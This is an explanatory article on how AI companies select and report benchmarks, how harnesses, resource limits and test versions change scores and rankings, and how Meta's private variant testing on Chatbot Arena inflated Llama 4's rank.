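# How technology companies choose AI benchmarks, and how changes of metric alter perceived progress

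## How AI models are scored, and who chooses the tests

AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science or 500 bugs to repair in real software, with a method for grading the results. The result is usually a single number, and far more people see that number than look at the test. Engineers use it to check their own work, businesses use it to shortlist models, and journalists cite it. Regulators have started to rely on it too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which models pose systemic risks.

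Benchmarks have influenced AI funding for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech test run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long funding shortage. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin and started the deep learning boom.

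### From a task to a published number

Benchmark authors choose the tasks. Many are university researchers, who gain citations and standing if the test becomes widely used, but AI companies also write tests and pay others to write them. A good test needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Tests can easily fall short of this. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of a medical imaging model that was highly accurate at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays, but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Language model tests have similar problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they tested, or no definition.

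The authors also decide whether to publish the questions. Publishing them lets anyone check the test, but the questions then spread across the web, and developers train models on web text. Test questions or answers can therefore end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none of those posted later. The usual defense is a held-out set of questions, which the authors keep from developers so that nobody can train on them.

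Whoever runs the test then picks the harness (many papers call it a scaffold), the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. The tester can be the developer, a leaderboard operator, or an external evaluator, which is a body outside the developer that runs or checks tests of its models. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that does this work, compares four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. All four use different prompts. The setup hardly matters on this test. One open model scored between 74% and 80% across various settings, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. The setup matters much more when the model has to edit files and run commands. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and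 that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

A developer benefits from testing its model with the harness that suits it best, and has a good reason to do so, since customers will use the model that way. An external evaluator comparing models will normally use the same harness for all of them.

Benchmark authors usually choose the metric, which is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. On multiple-choice tests, the metric is the share of questions answered correctly. For code, the authors write automatic checks and count the tasks on which the model's program passes. Some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade the answers, and the choice of that model can shift the score noticeably. Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley, uses people instead. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one, and the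 site uses the votes to calculate each model's Arena score.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Its operator decides which models to list and, if the ranking combines several benchmarks into an index, which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. A model that is strong in mathematics will rise when the operator adds a mathematics benchmark.

Finally, the developer chooses which scores to present in its release announcement, the blog post or press release that introduces a new model. It has many benchmarks to choose from. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different ones in 61 reports from major developers. The company also decides how many runs to average and which rivals to show alongside, and it sometimes leaves out tasks. OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of trouble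 with its infrastructure. Before choosing which version of a model to release, a company can also test private variants, which are unreleased versions entered anonymously on a public leaderboard.

Developers' own scores are not always inflated. Epoch AI compared companies' GPQA scores for the top models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Developers' and independent scores can differ more on tests that require a model to take actions. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by its developer's count and 77.6% in an independent harness. It attributes gaps of this size to prompts, extra computing and the practice of generating several solutions and picking one.

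### What a high score is worth

The most direct reward for a high score would be sales. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models, with scores on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which then combined eight benchmarks. Across 152 models, each additional index point was associated with a 3.9% higher price. But the index alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in price, and models with nearly equal scores could differ in price by a factor of a hundred. Most buyers also do not want the top score. The models people used for programming averaged 51 points and those they used for translation averaged 32, when the best model available scored more than 70.

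Share prices have moved more abruptly, but never for one clear reason. Pan and Goh reported in *Alibaba's AI reasoning model drives shares higher* that Alibaba's shares rose more than 8% in March 2025 after it released a model that it described as equal to DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese government had promised the industry more support the day before. In February 2026, shares in Zhipu, another Chinese developer, jumped 30% when it released GLM-5 and said the model came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on coding benchmarks. CNBC could not verify the claim, and the rally also coincided with encouraging words from policymakers.

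A company's shares can also fall when a rival scores well. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed third on the Intelligence Index. Until then, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best model on that index that anyone could download. Zhipu lost 35.1% of its market value between the closes of July 15 and 17, and its competitor MiniMax lost 17.1%. Taboga (2026) reports these figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* but declines to say that Kimi K3 caused the losses, because company earnings, a slide in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran fell in the same days. He also gives a reason not to overstate the influence of scores. When DeepSeek R1 shook the markets in January 2025, investors sold chipmakers' shares, and market commentary at the time pointed more to the model's reported low cost than to its test results.

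Companies spend heavily to score well on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to get one high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

Leaderboard operators also have commercial interests. Arena began selling detailed evaluations in September 2025, and its own *$100M in eight months* puts its annualized revenue above $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that this revenue may not recur because customers pay by use. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its customers, and Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among them. Arena therefore has a reason to keep developers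 happy, but also to protect its reputation, because its evaluations would be hard to sell if nobody trusted its rankings.

Because so much depends on benchmark scores, they are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. This can happen without cheating. If a team spends a month on the kinds of question its model got wrong, the model may improve, but its score may rise by more than its underlying ability.

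### Two models that trade places

A model's score can depend heavily on a setting that no announcement mentions, such as the amount of memory available during the test. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, 30 of which need heavy statistics. Model A tends to write short programs from scratch, while Model B first installs large software libraries. A tester runs both models with 2 gigabytes of memory and then with 16.

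| Memory | Model | Solved, of 70 ordinary tasks | Solved, of 30 statistical tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | A | 48 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 GB | B | 50 | 5 | 55% |
| 16 GB | A | 48 | 13 | 61% |
| 16 GB | B | 50 | 17 | 67% |

When the computer has little memory, it shuts Model B down on many statistical tasks while the model is still installing its libraries, and Model A leads by five points. With more memory, Model B leads by six. Both tests use the same models, tasks and metric. Both rankings are correct, but a customer with small servers should use the first.

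The numbers in that example are made up, but real models can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistical task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, on which some models run out of memory. The company's engineers tested one Claude model under six different limits on computing resources, and it scored 6 points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. With limits up to three times the recommended resources, the changes in score were small enough to be due to chance. The engineers advise being skeptical of any lead below 3 points unless the models are known to have been tested under the same settings.

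Rankings of real models can also reverse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with the stronger of two Claude models under one harness setting and came last under another, though the sample of tasks was small.

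It is less clear how often a change of harness reorders the models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a new harness changes the scores but roughly preserves the order, partly because it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the effect on rankings depends on the benchmark. Its measure of agreement between rankings under different harnesses ranged from 0.85 on one test to 0.15 on another, with a very wide margin of error at the low end. Both findings are consistent with the idea that settings rarely overturn a large lead but often determine the order when scores are close. Close scores are now normal among the top models. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, with scores of around 1,500, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index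 Report 2026* (2026).

### Four readings of a rising score

When a company announces that its new model scores eight points higher than the last one, the model may be more capable. The best evidence for that comes from changing only the model and keeping the rest of the test the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, in one version of the harness SWE-agent, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. If the harness stayed the same, it cannot explain the 24-point gain.

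But training aimed at the test could explain it. A developer can train on the test questions or, more subtly, on practice tasks built to resemble them. Branford and Kraft say people in the field assume the latter has happened with SWE-bench. New questions of the same kind help distinguish such training from general ability. A model that has learned to program will do about as well on them, while one that has memorized answers will fail, as GPT-4 did on the later Codeforces problems.

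A company can improve its reported scores without further training by choosing which results to publish. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the same agents on SWE-bench Verified repeatedly and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a company that ran its model five times and published the best score would gain about 1.7 points on average over publishing the mean. Choosing the most favorable benchmarks out of dozens can raise reported performance far more. Outsiders could detect such selection only from a full record of what the company ran, which they seldom get.

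Finally, the measurement may have changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Running the old model under the new settings shows how much of a gain comes from the change in measurement. Real announcements can mix all four, so an eight-point rise might be five points from ability and three from the harness.

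### Why tests have to change

Changing the measurement is often the honest choice, because a test no longer separates the top models once they all score close to the maximum. This is called saturation, and it can come quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test that its makers designed to be very hard for AI, rose 30 points in a year, according to Stanford HAI. *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates how much precision is lost as scores rise. In its toy model, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test fixes an AI model's place on a general index of capability to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4.

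Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then computing exp(−*R*²). The result is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly separated. They call a result of 0.7 or more "high," which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 reached that level. The count is sensitive to their choice to treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes ties more likely. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band of the scale, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed.

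Keeping test questions private did little to delay saturation in this sample. The evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but the result is plausible, since models can still improve at a task when secrecy prevents contamination. If the test was valid to begin with, saturation may just mean that models can now do the task.

Other tests need repair because their tasks are faulty. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 4.0, which fixed 19 tasks with unclear instructions or unreliable checks. They removed eight more tasks, two because every current model solved them every time and two because solutions had become public. They also reset the time and memory limits, using calibration experiments by Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study of hardware effects. Anthropic's models compete on this leaderboard, and grants from Anthropic, OpenAI and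 other organizations support its test runs. The maintainers do the work in public so that others can inspect each change.

They also adopted a numbering rule for revisions. If the first digit of the version changes, everyone must rerun their models. If the second changes, the existing answers only need to be regraded, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid. Readers can therefore tell from the version numbers that scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable.

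## What eleven companies put in their 2025 release announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued the benchmarks that 11 developers chose for their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, most of which only one developer used.

The researchers picked developers that performed strongly on Arena and appeared in Stanford's AI Index. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu, under its brand name Z.ai). The team recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each announcement. The announcements for 27 of the releases mentioned none. Companies describe the same test in different ways, so the team also sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories according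 to what each test's creators said it measured. One researcher did the sorting and the others reviewed it. Without a second, independent sorter, it is hard to know how much the categories depend on one person's judgment.

The dataset leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which companies usually put their safety results. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, but that shows only what companies advertise, and they may test far more. The dataset also doesn't record scores, so it can show that a company left a popular test out of its announcement, but not whether its model had done badly on it. Because the dataset covers only 2025, it cannot show whether companies chose differently in earlier years.

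### Many tests, few in common

Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

These figures overstate how fragmented the announcements look to a reader, because they give a test that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared dozens of times. Some variety is also expected. 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and had little time to spread, and a model built for images needs different tests from one built for code. The announcements do share a common core, as 74.5% of them included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

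The benchmarks that companies have in common can be the least informative. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular benchmark of 2025. In the tables accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a difference of about seven questions out of 198.

The popular general-knowledge tests are less general than their category suggests. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks test mathematics at least in part. A company that trains its models heavily on mathematics and science will therefore also score well on tests of "general" ability.

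### Labels, authors and known errors

Companies disagree about what a benchmark measures, and some label the same one differently in different announcements. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, was designed to test programming, but companies presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu listed it under reasoning in some of theirs, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence." Some of these differences are harmless, such as Alibaba's label "post-training," which refers to a stage of a model's development rather than an ability. But a reader who sees a high "reasoning" score in one announcement and a high "coding" score in another may not realize that both come from the same questions.

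More of the tests now come from industry. Of all the benchmark authors in the dataset, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the tests that Western developers used, industry's share reached 64.5%. In 36 cases, a developer reported its model's score on a benchmark it had written all or part of, and OpenAI used ten tests of its own.

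The trend may be weaker than it looks. The percentages are based on individual authors, so a paper with hundreds of authors outweighs many papers with only a few. Companies can also include their own tests in announcements as soon as they finish them, while academics have to wait for companies to notice theirs, so industry will tend to be overrepresented among the newest benchmarks. Baack and colleagues also treat SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI released it in August 2024.

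Companies kept using a test after criticism of it was published. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that 29% of them (±3.7 points) had official answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that review. The exam was only about six months old at the time and its use was still spreading, so the figure doesn't show that companies disregarded the criticism. If the error rate holds throughout chemistry, biology and medicine, which make up about 18% of the exam, it affects roughly 5% of all questions. That could easily reverse a two-point lead but not produce a 30-point rise.

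Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices." Their data support the word "flexible" but are weaker evidence of motives, since a company might choose an unusual test because it makes the model look good or because it suits the model's purpose.

### Comparison tables that mix test conditions

Even when two companies report the same test, they may have run it differently. In December 2023, for example, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and printed 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 beside it. Google had let Gemini reason through each question 32 times and, if enough of the answers agreed, took the most common one. The GPT-4 figure came from OpenAI, which had shown the model five sample questions and taken a single answer. Google labeled the methods in its table, but readers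 who compared only the two scores would have missed the difference. Google's technical report gave results for both models under both methods. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 attempts, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five sample questions and one answer.

Tables of this kind are still common. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all announced major models in the first week of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their tables and found that on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 75.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 67.4%. Each company tested its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from leaderboards or the rivals'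 own announcements, and no one had run all four models in a single experiment.

Marie accepts reusing a published score if the conditions match, but he worries that a company can give its new model the newest harness and the most computing while using older or less carefully tuned results for its rivals. Meta's comparison on DeepSWE was fairly sound in this respect. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), a software agency's blog post, Meta used the same harness as the public leaderboard from which it took the other scores. But its lead over the best model on that leaderboard was 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* notes that Meta also ran Muse Spark at a "max" setting that customers could not yet use, because Meta was still testing its safety. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the version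 available to customers tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, at 61 points, while Fable 5.1 had 66.

The mixing is easiest to see in the scores of Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model that all the companies used for comparison. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, in OpenAI's announcement and in the benchmark table of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| Claude Opus 5 on | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
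|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, partial credit) | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 59.8% | 56.4% | not shown |
| Terminal-Bench | 52.3% (version 4.0) | 52.6% (version 4.0) | 86.7% (version 2.1) |

OpenAI explains part of the OSWorld gap in its footnotes. It used a subset of tasks that work without internet access and kept the official grading, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 5 in OpenAI's table with a score of 72.6%, but Anthropic's figure of 75.4% for Opus 5 would put Opus 5 ahead. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and got scores 2.4 to 4.0 points below Anthropic's. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, practically ties with GPT-6 Astra if Anthropic's score is used, but is 2.5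 points behind with OpenAI's.

The choice of version matters even more. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Meta shows GPT-5.6 Sol two points ahead of Opus 5. On version 4.0, Opus 5 leads Sol by about 15 points in both of the other companies' tables. The tasks and limits were revised between versions, and the harness probably differed too, since Meta used its own while the version 4.0 results for Sol and Opus 5 came from their makers' programming tools. The tables don't show how much each change contributed.

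A single instruction can also skew a benchmark comparison. FrontierCode, a test by the AI company Cognition, deducts points when a model changes files unrelated to its task. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message, similar to one in its own programming tool, that told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced unrelated changes, but it reported the score without that instruction. Astra scored 53.3% on the harder part of the test, and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. OpenAI says it did not optimize the message for the test, and people who use its tool get a similar one, so Astra's score fairly represents OpenAI's product, but the two scores are a poor comparison of the models.

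These tables include results where the company's own model lost. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date," yet a rival beat it in three of the six rows of its coding table. Muse Spark trailed at least one rival in six of Meta's eleven rows. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* described a policy of reporting the most favorable score available for each rival, whether from the rival or from Meta's own tests.

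Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on DeepSWE and FrontierCode, and Anthropic left both benchmarks out of the summary table in its system card. But it discussed them a few pages later, and it also left out of the table a coding test on which Fable 5.1 came first.

Companies have more freedom to choose which competitors they compare themselves with. Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. OpenAI's tables don't include Muse Spark, which scored higher than Astra on DeepSWE. The releases were only days apart, so OpenAI may not have had time to include it.

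### Tests that only the company can see

Some results come from tests that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's tables include "Internal Design Tasks," "Internal Data Science Tasks" and "Internal Database Migration Tasks," and Astra comes first in all three. Several of the safety results are also internal. On Meta's internal index of how well models follow instructions, its own model came last among the three companies' current models. Anthropic says its model leads on most of its "internal and partner benchmarks" in the life sciences.

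Companies also use results from customers' private tests as advertising. OpenAI's announcement quotes Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street, which both say Astra set a new best result on their internal benchmarks. Such tests may be closer to real work than public ones, but readers can't see the tasks, the grading or the results of models that did nearly as well.

Preventing contamination is a legitimate reason to keep a test secret. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might already have been exposed to the old software flaws used in public security tests, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's score to a limit on the number of steps and reports that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Measured against that higher score, the improvement is a little more than threefold,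 not sevenfold as the table suggests. Astra's gain still looks large, but readers know about the limit only because OpenAI disclosed it, and with an internal test they have no other way to find out.

### Evidence that developers report honestly

Epoch AI took the best model it had run from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those reported by others. It found no significant differences. For seven of the models, it used the developer's published score. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed.

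The largest gap in a developer's favor was for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 69.8% in Meta's report and 67.0% in Epoch's run. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly higher in Epoch's run than in DeepSeek's own.

The comparison could only have detected fairly large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. An extra two points would have gone undetected, and the September tables show that two points can change the order of the leading models. The seven results are a little more informative together. Six of the self-reported scores were above Epoch's, and on average the seven were 1.1 points higher. If the errors are independent, the true average could plausibly be between 1 point below Epoch's scores and 3 points above them. That rules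 out widespread large inflation on this test, but not a small upward bias.

Epoch's rerun also cannot detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will do just as well when someone else runs the test. It cannot detect selective reporting either, because it starts from a test that the companies had already chosen to report. The result may not carry over to tests of programming or computer use, where the harness matters more.

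In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed the choice of tests more directly by asking whether models look more capable on benchmarks that companies report than on those they ignore. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the study, which includes its own models.

Their method puts every model and benchmark on one scale, and Epoch also uses it for its public capabilities index. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

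score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To look for gaming, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. That group includes SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, while the other includes a test based on the factory-building game Factorio. The researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that both groups would be similarly hard, which left nine reported tests and ten unreported ones. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they had to include one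 benchmark in both groups. They repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results.

Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, equal to two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into random halves and measured the gap between them. The *p*-values, which give the share of random splits that produced a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. None fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not significant evidence of gaming.

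It is not strong evidence of its absence either. With so few benchmarks, random splits alone produce large gaps. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed, an average *p*-value of 0.22 implies that the difference would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. That is equivalent to four to six months of progress, and at least as large as the distance between the first and tenth best models in the study (about 0.2 units).

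The two groups only approximate what the researchers wanted to compare. A benchmark was classified as one that every company optimized for if a single developer had published a score on it, and an average over all models could hide one company that games its tests. Both problems would make gaming harder to find. The comparison could also overstate gaming. Companies may report coding and mathematics tests because they work hardest on those skills, and a gap between the groups would then reflect real ability.

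A company can make its model look better by choosing which accurate scores to publish, because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their overall capability, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Anthropic could therefore appear to lead in a table of coding tests, and Google in a table of image tests, even if every score were accurate.

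This kind of selection has less effect on the apparent speed of the whole field. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median estimated rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Companies do not choose at random, so a deliberate selection could shift the estimate further, but creating several years of apparent progress on this scale would take a much stronger bias than reordering ten models that are about four months apart.

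## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of Llama 4

A company can improve its ranking by choosing among its models as well as among tests. Before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it tested dozens of private variants on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. Meta then released a different version to the public from the one that had reached second place.

A group of researchers and Arena then disagreed over how much private testing can raise a score. The researchers put the gain at 50 points or more, and Arena put it at about 11. Much of the disagreement concerns how the site turns votes into scores and how much a company's variants differ from one another.

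### From votes to an Arena score

If Arena simply ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. It therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors who meet in pairs, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. Every AI model *i* has a strength *β*ᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model *i* to model *j* is

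P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)).

Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a more readable scale:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × *β*.

Only the difference between two models' scores matters. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes out of eleven, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%. According to Stanford HAI, 22 points separated the best models from four leading companies in March 2026, so voters should have preferred the first to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

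The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it assumes that voters judge all models on the same kinds of question, and that the votes for each model are an unbiased sample of its performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing breaks the sampling assumption. If a company enters several variants and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high because it is the highest of several samples.

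The more votes a model receives, the less its score depends on luck. For a model facing equally strong opponents, the standard error after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

### The two versions of Maverick

In early April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranking confused users, who found the model no better than those ranked below it. It turned out that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental," and had released a different one.

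Meta's release announcement did describe the model on Arena as an experimental chat version, but readers could easily miss that the high-scoring model was not available to them. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

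In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection, promised to update their rules, and added the public version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd. The two versions were from the same model family, so much of the difference in rank probably came from how well each suited Arena's voters.

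In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Branford and Kraft, who quote the remark, treat it as an admission of manipulation. It suggests that the Arena entry was more than a mix-up over names, but LeCun does not name the other benchmarks in it. On GPQA Diamond, at least, the released model's result held up when Epoch AI reran the test.

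### An audit by a competitor

Singh and colleagues published their criticism of Arena at the end of April 2025, a few weeks after the Maverick episode. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, or at its research lab. They began looking into the site in late 2024 because it seemed to show voters their model, Aya Expanse, less often than models from larger companies. They disclose all this in the paper. Their interest is a reason to check their interpretations carefully, but much of their evidence consists of counts that Arena could correct if they were wrong.

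The researchers combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena removed private variants from the data it released, so to find them, the researchers ran a program from January to March 2025 that started about 150 contests a day on the site and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the rankings.

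In this way the team identified 64 private models from ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten and Amazon seven. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in the NeurIPS conference version and refers only to "one provider."

The count of 27 is an estimate, because models' answers about who made them can be wrong. Arena's own experimental systems gave OpenAI or Google as their maker, and the researchers reassigned them to Arena based on the systems' names. Seven of Meta's 27, named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7," gave between one and four answers each. The count could also be too low, because the program could not identify 14 other models and ran for only three months. Those months covered the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total may look unusually high next to those of companies that were not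 about to release a model.

In its published reply, Arena did not contest the number, but it objected to the claim that it had an unstated policy of favoring certain companies. It wrote that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count six Cohere variants, and say the company entered them for this research and had never tested privately before. Days before the paper appeared, LMArena, as the site was then called, had publicized private testing in a post celebrating more than 300 pre-release tests.

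OpenAI and xAI ran few tests, which counts against the idea that the largest companies all received special treatment. But in the same reply, Arena promised that its rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about this. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, which may not have known that they could enter any.

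### Who gets the questions

Each contest also gives developers useful data, a question from a real user. Companies that connect their own models to the site see every question those models receive. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

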